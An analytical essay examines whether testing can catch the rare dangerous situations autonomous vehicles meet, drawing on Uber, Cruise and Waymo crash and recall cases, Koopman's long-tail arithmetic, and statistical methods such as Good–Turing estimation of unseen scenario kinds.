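The pedestrian example left out several factors, including a bicycle that the pedestrian is pushing. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

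This comes closest to a missing factor, though everyone at Uber must have known that people cross roads in such places. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety operator, who was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object is reclassified.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash in San Francisco in March 2023, in which a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back half of an articulated bus. The software had tracked the front half and ignored the back half. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

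In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into another lane. Waymo's software predicted the pickup's path wrongly because the pickup was not moving in the direction it faced. Waymo updated the software and filed a recall for 444 vehicles in February 2024.

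Cruise and Waymo surely had buses, pickups and tow trucks on their lists, but they had not prepared for vehicles that move in a way their shape does not suggest. This counts as either a missing factor (the angle between the parts of a vehicle, or between its heading and its motion) or a rare combination of familiar objects, depending on in how much detail the developers had described a vehicle.

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. The software then lost track of her, and the robotaxi pulled over, dragging her underneath. According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to portray the accident as an unforeseeable freak event.

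She came to be in front of the car in an unusual way, but any collision with a pedestrian can leave a person under the car. An analyst using STPA, a hazard analysis method for finding when each command would be unsafe, could have identified "pull over while a person is under the car" without knowing how the person got there. Cruise had designed the pullover manoeuvre to make the road safer after an incident, so the case is best described as a known response in a combination nobody had allowed for. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

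### Waymo's recalls since 2025

Waymo has the best documented recent record, and the table shows six of its recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the fleet size for the two most recent.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software release of November 2024 |
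| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Update complete in November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing whether it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water and drove into it | Limits on operation; final remedy pending when Waymo filed |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones on freeways | Update complete in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy pending |
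| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against a police officer's signal | Update complete in November 2026 |

Some reports contain too little information to classify the incidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which covers the chains and gates, Waymo reported no cause. The testers may never have tried a thin chain across a driveway, or they may have tried it and found that the car usually stopped.

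### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. With these predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

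School buses are familiar, and Waymo had rules for stopping at them and for keeping out of their way. The failure came from a combination of known elements, when the two rules acted together after a change in a third part of the software. The street had not changed, but by Waymo's account an update had made a safe scenario unsafe, which repeating old tests can miss.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as two million miles a week, or about 14 million over those seven weeks. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a 100,000-mile test drive would most likely not have revealed the defect.

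The defect may not account for all the violations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases since May, which suggests that some came before the August release. In Texas, Austin Independent School District's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) counted 19, including one that occurred while a student was still in the road. The 25 cases are about twice the number of citations, although a violation does not always lead to one.

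Austin also complained that five of its cases came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. Those cases are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo was still installing it on its cars until 17 November. But in December Waymo was confident enough in its fixes to refuse to suspend service near schools, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

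An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 is more telling because every car had the update by then. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The morning was clear and dry, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus.

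The software had handled the bus correctly up to that point. A test scenario that contained only the car, the bus and the children would have missed this failure, because the error came from the system's remote assistant, hundreds of miles away. Developers who assume the assistant always answers correctly have fixed a factor at its default, as the pedestrian example fixes the grip at 0.8.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether Waymo's earlier remedy for school bus violations had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) gives the query's number as RQ26006 and the remedy date as 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens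 probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That reply is consistent with the incident dates if Waymo's later changes worked and the original remedy did not. Whatever the query finds, by early 2026 Waymo knew about the problem with stopped school buses but had not yet solved it.

### Flood water and freeway roadworks

Waymo's software could recognise water on the road, the factor missing from the pedestrian example. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The report describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads.

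So the factor was on the list, but the rule for responding to it was inadequate. In ISO 21448's terms, this looks more like an insufficiency of specification than of performance, since the sensors worked. The city also had two flash flood warnings in force that day, as FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to further restrict the conditions in which its cars could drive. Such limits take effect quickly, but they rely on the company knowing where and when a road may flood. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle must also respond safely when conditions push it outside its operational design domain at short notice. Water that rises during a trip can do this.

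On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated the software, and the cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

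The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the November filings, lists eight such entries between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo placed tighter limits on the cars' operation on 6 November, but three more entered a marked construction zone on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", a phrase quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo stopped its freeway service nationwide.

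Roadworks get little attention in the methods that Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed, but according to the recall report, Waymo's software already had a category for construction zones and a priority to assign to them. Koopman and Widen had described a robotaxi stuck in the wet concrete of a construction site two years earlier, so the industry knew of the hazard. But the cars met cones, signs and patrol cars arranged in a way that the software did not always recognize as a closure. A developer can therefore include construction zones in a list of scenarios and still miss most of the forms they take.

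### An officer and a child hidden from view

The other recall of November 2026 followed a crash in May at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, the software did not retain the officer's command while the officer was out of sight.

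Hand signals were on Waymo's list, since the car obeyed one, and blocked views are among the most common problems in city traffic. The failure required a hand signal followed by an obstruction. That combination was untested or badly tested, and a pairwise test might miss it if the test table recorded only whether an officer and an obstruction were present.

A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 resembles the pedestrian example more closely. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before it struck the child, who reported minor injuries, according to NTSB (2026). A car at that speed stops in about 7.5 metres, given the example's half-second delay and dry-road grip. The example's grid starts at 25 metres, so it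 does not include a crash like this one. The testers would have needed to add a parked vehicle and reduce the minimum distance to cover it.

A child running out between parked cars near a school is a well-known driving hazard. Whether Waymo handled it badly depends on whether 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour, which the investigators have not yet decided.

### The San Francisco power cut

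On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm, and that so many cars asked at once that the answers came late. By Waymo's count, its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

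A simulated test with one car and one dark signal would have passed, and the software could apparently handle that situation. The factor that mattered was the number of cars requesting help at the same time, which is a property of the fleet and its support staff. The usual scenario format describes one vehicle under test and the road users around it, so it has no place for this factor, whatever list of parameters is used.

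People outside the company had publicly raised this possibility more than a year before the power cut. Koopman and Widen described an earlier mass stranding of robotaxis, attributed to a phone network that a concert had overloaded, and asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or the power to traffic signals.

A safety requirement can also leave out a type of harm, and adding scenario parameters does not fix that. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. A car that stops in front of a fire engine without hitting anything would pass a test that only requires it to avoid collisions.

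### What the cases cannot show

These incidents are known because someone reported or filmed them, so they are not a random sample of failures. NHTSA opened the school bus investigation because of media reports and the Santa Monica one because of a crash report. In Austin, the buses carried cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. The same behaviour would probably have gone unrecorded where nobody was filming.

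Regulators do not hear about failures that developers prevent before release, for example when an engineer thinks of a towed vehicle facing the wrong way and fixes the software. The cases therefore cannot show what share of the relevant factors developers find in advance.

Outsiders also cannot count how many failures came from missing factors, because the test spaces are private. Most of the cases above look like untested combinations or known situations that the software handled badly, and only Tempe and the power cut come close to a missing factor. But the documents are biased toward that result, because a company filing a recall has to name a defect and can name only a trigger it has recognised. A crash caused by something nobody has identified may be recorded as late braking. Hindsight is also a problem, since almost any hazard seems foreseeable once it has happened, and in some of these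 cases the documents do not show who had foreseen it.

Waymo features heavily here because it is large, owns its cars and can trace their software. Other companies' vehicles may meet just as many surprises.

The cases show that learning about a dangerous scenario can be easier than removing it. Waymo knew about stopped buses in October 2025 and about freeway closures in April 2026, and both problems continued after its first attempts to fix them. In ISO 21448 terms, the scenarios had moved from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous) and stayed there.

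### Miles driven and crashes

By July 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles (160 million km) without a human driver. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars", published after the flood recall, puts the total at 170 million miles.

Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). For all crashes with injuries, BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figure as 80% fewer. The later claim that Waymo is 13 times safer in crashes with pedestrians is equivalent to about 92% fewer. All these figures come from Waymo, but NPR adds that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter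 Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Unlike any simulated campaign, this record includes glare, worn tyres, odd vehicles and factors nobody has named, at roughly the rates at which they occur on the streets where the fleet drives. If missing factors often led to injuries there, the comparison with human drivers would look worse. The record provides little evidence about roads the company avoids, and the cars no longer drive on freeways or in some flood conditions. It also combines many software versions, which can obscure a problem like the school bus defect, which appeared with one release and lasted a few months.

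Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not lead to a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect or from the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November 2026. A fleet can therefore have a much better crash rate than human drivers while its cars repeatedly pass stopped school buses.

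## Are there too many rare dangerous situations to find by testing?

A crash rate measures how often a fleet crashes, but not how many different situations cause the crashes. Two fleets might have the same crash rate even though one keeps crashing in the same few situations and the other crashes in a new situation almost every time. The first fleet's developers can fix its problems one after another, while each fix to the second fleet prevents very few future crashes.

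Many researchers fear that traffic keeps producing new problems because it has a long tail of very many situations that are each rare but together too probable to ignore. Abrecht and colleagues add that automated vehicles drive in an open world, which varies practically without limit and changes over time. Any finite set of recordings will therefore miss part of it.

### A hundred kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

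In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) calculated how a long tail of rare surprises would affect a test programme. He assumed a vehicle with one critical mishap per 100 million miles. Testers have to drive three to ten times that distance to check the rate, so he set the test distance at a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He also assumed the vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and compared a world with 100 kinds of surprise to one with 100,000.

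| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between encounters with one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Expected encounters with each kind in a billion test miles | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds met at least once | over 99.99% | 1% |
| After fixing every kind met | Probably no surprises left | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

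The 1% is the chance that testers meet a particular kind at least once. If encounters are independent and happen at a constant rate, and testers expect m of them, the chance of meeting none is e^(−m). With 100,000 kinds, m is 0.01, so the chance of at least one encounter is 1 − e^(−0.01), or 0.995%. The testers meet and fix about 995 kinds. The other 99,005 together still cause one surprise per 1.01 million miles. Halving the original rate would take about 69 billion miles of testing, compared with 69 million if there were only 100 kinds.

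If the testers postponed all repairs until the end, they would record about 1,000 surprises in either world. About 900 of these would be repeats if there were 100 kinds, but only about five if there were 100,000. Developers can therefore tell from a careful log which world they are closer to, and statisticians can estimate from such counts how much remains unseen.

Koopman's figures assume that the kinds are independent, that every fix works without causing a new problem, and that a fix for one kind does nothing for any other. Assuming that every fix works makes testing look more effective than it is. With 100 kinds, a problem that survives its repair turns up again within about 100 million miles, and the engineers can try again. With 100,000 kinds, discovering that the repair had failed would take another 100 billion miles on average. New defects could also cancel the gain from the fixes.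 The Waymo update that led cars to pass stopped school buses produced roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A single defect that frequent would outweigh the benefit of all 995 fixes more than 80 times over.

Most of the case against Koopman's pessimism about testing is that it assumes fixes do not generalize, which may make testing look worse than it is.

### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes it hard to train a car for known dangers. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that safety-critical events are so uncommon that most driving data contains very little information about them.

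At each step of training a neural network, the software uses a batch of data to estimate the gradient, which is the change to the network's parameters that would improve its performance fastest. Suppose only a fraction p of the data comes from safety-critical events, and the contributions of the remaining data average out to zero. The remaining data still adds random scatter to the estimate. Liu and Feng prove that, under a further simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/p times what it would be if the software counted only the critical events. If one data point in a million is critical, the software needs at least a million times as much data for the same precision. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because safety-critical events become rarer.

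Developers can avoid much of the testing by concentrating on the critical events. The University of Michigan (2023), where Liu works, reported that AI-trained virtual vehicles made testing thousands of times faster on tracks that imitated city streets and highways. However, Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the paper, note that crashes alone may not be enough to train the network, which also has to learn from near misses.

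This remedy helps with events that are rare but listed. In the pedestrian example, if the simulator makes 1% of its streets wet, testers can raise the share to 50% and correct for the change when calculating the overall risk. If the simulator has no wet streets, their share stays at zero however much testers multiply it. The Michigan method trains a network to steer the surrounding vehicles into dangerous manoeuvres. It can make reckless lane changes thousands of times more common, but it cannot flood the road.

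Liu and Feng (2024) also argue that it is not essential whether dangerous events have a long-tailed distribution. They are right about the difficulty of learning. In Koopman's example, dangerous events make up the same share of driving whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000, so the theorem gives the same penalty for both. But the distribution matters to developers who find and fix kinds one at a time, because a billion miles of driving removes nearly all the surprises if there are 100 kinds and 1% of them if there are 100,000.

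### Ordinary things in new combinations

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the data that trained the vehicle. This is broader than the bizarre events that the phrase "long tail" suggests, such as an aeroplane on the road. A high-visibility vest is an edge case for a car whose training drives avoided construction zones. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

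Other edge cases involve only familiar objects. Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Every training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. A tester could make each of them a parameter, try all the combinations, and still miss the difference, because it depends on whether the pole is attached to the ground. So what looks like a rare combination of parameters can also be a case where the tester left one out.

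Koopman says that whenever an automated vehicle without an equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case. This definition is useful to engineers because it directs them to the training data. But under it, calling a situation an edge case doesn't excuse the mistake as unlucky or show that mistakes are rare. Others use the term more narrowly. Tech Brew, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that many robotaxi mishaps, including those with school buses, are not edge cases because the situations are relatively common.

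Engineers usually respond to an edge case by collecting or creating examples of it and retraining the system. But according to Koopman, there are effectively infinitely many edge cases, and retraining may not work even on those that engineers have identified. He suspects that unwanted behaviour is harder to remove with end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system covers most of the path from sensor data to driving decisions. Finding out which new data would change the behaviour can be laborious.

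His example is the school bus problem. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (2026) reported that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, some after the November update and the December recall. The later violations support the claim that fixes can fail, but they are weaker evidence for his explanation, because a human assistant made the error on 12 January.

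Koopman asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, not whether they can catch every one. He thinks that point is "easily a decade away", if they can reach it at all. In his view, companies have already conceded that they cannot, because they employ remote assistants to help when a car's software has low confidence about what to do.

### When one fix covers many kinds

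The most important objection to Koopman's arithmetic is that situations resemble one another. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and a fix for one member works for the whole family. The car meets each family about once per billion miles, so a billion test miles will reveal about 63% of the families (1 − e^(−1)). Fixing these leaves one surprise per 2.7 million miles, compared with one per 1.01 million without generalization. If each family has 1,000 members, there are only 100 families, and a billion test miles is again enough.

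The number of kinds of rare dangerous situations depends partly on the software. A fallen motorcyclist by day, at night and in the rain counts as three kinds for a detector that has to learn each case separately, but as one kind for a detector that can generalize across those conditions.

Some developers rely on software that can reason about new situations instead of trying to collect every case. Tech Brew quotes Ed Olson, the chief executive of the robotaxi company May Mobility, who compares collecting edge cases to a game of Pokémon and says it does not work very well because new situations keep turning up. A 16-year-old with a few hours of instruction can handle them by reasoning about how the world works. Liu and Feng (2024) also note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and they name better generalization and reasoning as one of three ways to overcome rarity.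 The comparison with people shows that a driver does not need to have seen every case, but not that current software can reason as well as a teenager, who has sixteen years of experience of people and objects before the first lesson.

Mobileye proposes to repair whole families deliberately. In *Driving The Long Tail*, its chief technology officer and chief executive, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), argue that collecting more data is too slow on its own. They model a trained system's error as proportional to n^(−α), where n is the amount of data and α is typically below 0.1. With α = 0.1, reducing the error from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

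Their analysis links this to the distribution of situations. If the i-th most common situation has a probability proportional to i^(−β), then α = (β − 1)/(2β). A heavy tail with β = 1.25 gives the discouraging 0.1. A lighter tail with β = 2 gives 0.25, and the same improvement then takes 10¹⁶ times as much data, which is still far out of reach. Unlike in Liu and Feng's theorem, the shape of the tail affects how much data learning takes.

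Their alternative is a program called Meteor, which examines a driving model's failures and suggests a common cause in words. In one example, the model seems to give too little weight to a person whose head or legs are hidden. Meteor then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar cases, such as "feet hidden by car hood", and checks whether the model does significantly worse on them than on average. If it does, the developers train the model on those cases, adding generated video where there are too few recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable".

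The method could let developers use one failure to represent thousands, which they would need to do if there were 100,000 kinds of rare dangerous situations. But Meteor starts from failures in the training data and accepts only those it can describe and reproduce. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, which are essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. If much of the danger comes from such combinations, Meteor leaves much of it unaddressed. Neither post reports how far Meteor has reduced failures, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in the answer.

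### When many surprises need the same response

A car may not need to recognise an unfamiliar object or situation to handle it safely. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) note in a caption in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that a car that knows an obstacle exists can steer around it. A sofa, a ladder and a dead deer therefore pose the same kind of problem. Abrecht and colleagues describe a car that mistakes a road sign it has never seen for another sign. The error is harmless if both signs mean stop.

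Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowing down because something seemed odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a thin cable leash that he could not see. If he had driven between them, his car would have caught the leash. He did not need to have met this situation before, or to understand it immediately, because slowing down gave him time to work it out.

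Slowing down or stopping is probably enough for many surprises on a city street, which may be the best reason to think that a few responses can handle many situations. But the car has to recognize the surprise first. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so the car may not slow down when it should. Safe Autonomy's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, the summary of a position paper from 2018, concluded that vehicles need a way to detect surprises.

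Stopping also isn't always safe. A car that brakes hard for a harmless plastic bag can cause a rear-end collision, and the robotaxis that stopped during the San Francisco power cut blocked traffic.

### How fast do new situations appear?

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the title of his slide about the real world. The answer depends on how quickly new kinds of dangerous situation appear as a fleet drives more miles, so nobody can settle it by argument. If new kinds become much rarer, there are few enough for developers to work through. No developer appears to publish a count of new kinds against miles driven.

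*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) comes closest to a measurement. It used a computer to group recorded highway traffic into 64 or 128 scenario categories. With more categories, each one was rarer, and the researchers needed more data before they could consider the set complete. This contradicted an earlier study, which had found that the number of categories made no difference. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because the same recordings can look nearly complete or far from complete depending on how finely an analyst divides them.

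For safety, it makes sense to count dangerous situations in groups, each covered by a single fix. Developers could measure how many situations a fix covers by fixing a failure and then testing the new software on variations of that failure, but the result would apply only to their own system.

Without such measurements, developers give round-number estimates of how much driving data they need. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "reality has a super long tail of complexity" (CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). Later that year, Carscoops reported that Tesla's cars had passed 10.03 billion miles with the company's driver-assistance system switched on and were adding about 29 million a day, but it considered unsupervised driving still not close.

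The missed target doesn't show whether Tesla faces few or many kinds of rare dangerous situations, but Koopman's arithmetic shows why a number of miles means little without the number of kinds. With 100 kinds, 10 billion miles would reveal each about a hundred times. With 100,000 kinds and no generalization, the same mileage would reveal 9.5% of them, and halving the surprise rate would take more than six years at 29 million miles a day.

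Most of those miles would also be uneventful. According to Tech Brew, the chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional said that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful. Developers therefore try to create rare situations instead of waiting for them. In February, Waymo (2026) presented a simulator that can generate a tornado, snow on a tropical street and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Two months later, the Waymo car in San Antonio drove into real flood water. Waymo had clearly thought of floods, but the demonstration doesn't show whether it had tested its driving software on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit.

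## Can statistics bound the risk from scenarios never seen?

Ecologists who trap insects in a forest can use how often they caught each species to estimate how much of the insect life they missed. Engineers can treat kinds of driving scenario the same way. They cannot name the kinds missing from their recordings, but they may be able to estimate how probable those kinds are, and so bound the risk from them.

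Suppose each recorded scenario has a probability p of being a particular kind, independently of the others. The chance that this kind appears in none of n recorded scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. If p is one in 100,000, it therefore takes about 300,000 recorded scenarios for the kind to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. After 100,000, there is still a 37% chance that it has not appeared.

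That calculation bounds the probability of only one kind of scenario at a time. If there are 1,000 kinds, each with a probability of one in 100,000, then 300,000 recordings will miss about 50 of them. Together, those 50 make up about one scenario in 2,000.

### Collecting scenario types like football stickers

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, used similar reasoning to work out when developers can stop collecting data. They started from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many stickers a football fan must buy to fill an album if some stickers are rarer than others. Their method has four steps:

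1. Developers sort recorded driving into scenario types, such as a lane change or emergency braking, and calculate each type's share.
2. They add an imagined type with a probability of their choice and scale down the other shares so that the total is still 1.
3. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the imagined one, and repeats this many times.
4. The developers find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.

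If they have more recordings than that and have found no new type, they conclude that their list contains every type at least as common as the imagined one.

Hauer and colleagues tried this on four sets of scenario types, three of them fictional. When the imagined type had a probability of one in 1,000, a set of 15 types needed 2,991 recordings and a set of 45 needed 3,001, both close to the 3,000 that the formula 3/p gives. A set of 30 types needed 46,007, because some of its types had a probability of one in 10,000 and the collector had to record those too.

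*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* applied the method to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The researchers trained a neural network to group three-second scenes by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. They tried 64, 128 and 256 categories, although the network used only 253 of the 256. The table shows how many recordings are needed for 95% confidence.

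| Categories | Imagined category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

When the imagined category is fairly common, doubling the number of categories from 64 to 128 multiplies the data needed by almost eight. When it is very rare, the number of categories makes no difference. The paper states that a more probable imagined category requires more data, but its table shows the opposite.

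Hauer and colleagues found similar figures for 15 and 45 types. The researchers think this contradicts their own results, but the two seem compatible to me. Finer categories include rarer ones, and the rarest category determines how long the collector must wait. The network's training data contained 9,841 scenes, so a category with a single scene has a measured probability of about one in 10,000. Collecting it takes about 29,500 draws, close to the figure for 128 categories.

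The larger figures also overstate how many recordings a developer needs to detect a new category. Ruling out an unseen category that makes up one in 1,000 recordings takes about 3,000 recordings, however many categories are already on the list. The other 27,000 recordings in the 128-category row are for collecting rare categories that the researchers already knew.

The researchers' 9,841 scenes were enough for only one of the nine cases in the table, the one with 64 categories and an imagined category with a probability of one in 1,000. They had also balanced the data to make left lane changes, right lane changes and driving straight on about equally common, so the shares in their calculation are not those on a real motorway. The method requires developers to choose the probability of the imagined category, and it covers only one such category, not all the missing ones together.

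### Kinds that appear exactly once

The Good–Turing estimator addresses the combined probability of everything unseen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during their work on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. The probability that the next observation is of a new kind is approximately

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

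Suppose a fleet records 100,000 pedestrian crossings and its developers sort them into kinds by car speed, pedestrian speed and step-out distance. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the probability that the next crossing is of an unseen kind is about 40/100,000, or one in 2,500.

This works because any of the 100,000 recorded crossings, picked at random, can be treated as the latest to arrive. It would be new only if no other crossing were of the same kind, which is true of exactly 40 of them. The number of kinds that appeared once therefore helps estimate how likely the next crossing is to be of a new kind.

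The estimate needs no assumption about how many kinds exist or how their probabilities are distributed, but it needs independent observations from a fixed distribution. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error in the worst case is about 0.61/n, where n is the number of observations. For 100,000 crossings, that corresponds to a typical error of 0.0025, six times the estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a guarantee, valid for every distribution, that the unseen probability exceeds its expected value by more than ε with a probability of at most e^(−ε²n). For 95% confidence and 100,000 crossings, ε is about 0.0055.

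Both results hold even for the least favourable distribution. In the example, the count of 40 would probably vary between about 28 and 52 across samples, so the estimate is likely to be much more accurate than in the worst case. But developers who want a guarantee without further assumptions get a much weaker bound.

The car may handle most unseen kinds of crossing well, so 0.0004 is an estimated upper limit on how often they lead to failure. That limit, one failure in 2,500 crossings, would still be too high for a taxi that passes many pedestrians every day.

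The estimator can also help developers decide where to collect data. An algorithm in the 2012 paper estimates, for each of several sources, the chance that its next item will be new. A company with fleets in two cities could compare the share of crossings seen only once in each city and send more cars where that share is higher.

Marcel Böhme has applied Good–Turing to fuzzing, a form of software testing that runs a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. Each path an input takes through the code can count as a kind. The number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path. If every undiscovered bug lies on a new path, this is also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals such a bug.

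The estimator suits fuzzing better than driving, because a fuzzing tool generates the inputs itself, runs them with little compute and records exactly which code each one reached. But many of these tools favour inputs similar to those that recently found something new, so the inputs no longer come from a fixed distribution and the estimate can be wrong.

No published work seems to apply Good–Turing to recorded driving. The closest is *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which uses data from wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions. It extends Good–Turing to kinds with too few examples for a model to learn from, and reports that about 95% of the probability in both domains lies in kinds with fewer than five examples.

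That number should be treated with caution. Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing estimate, but they calculated the results from each kind's share of the sample, which assigns zero probability to any kind that never appeared. The hospital data also contained only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis code, so few diagnoses could have reached five cases.

### An icy crossing that looks like a dry one

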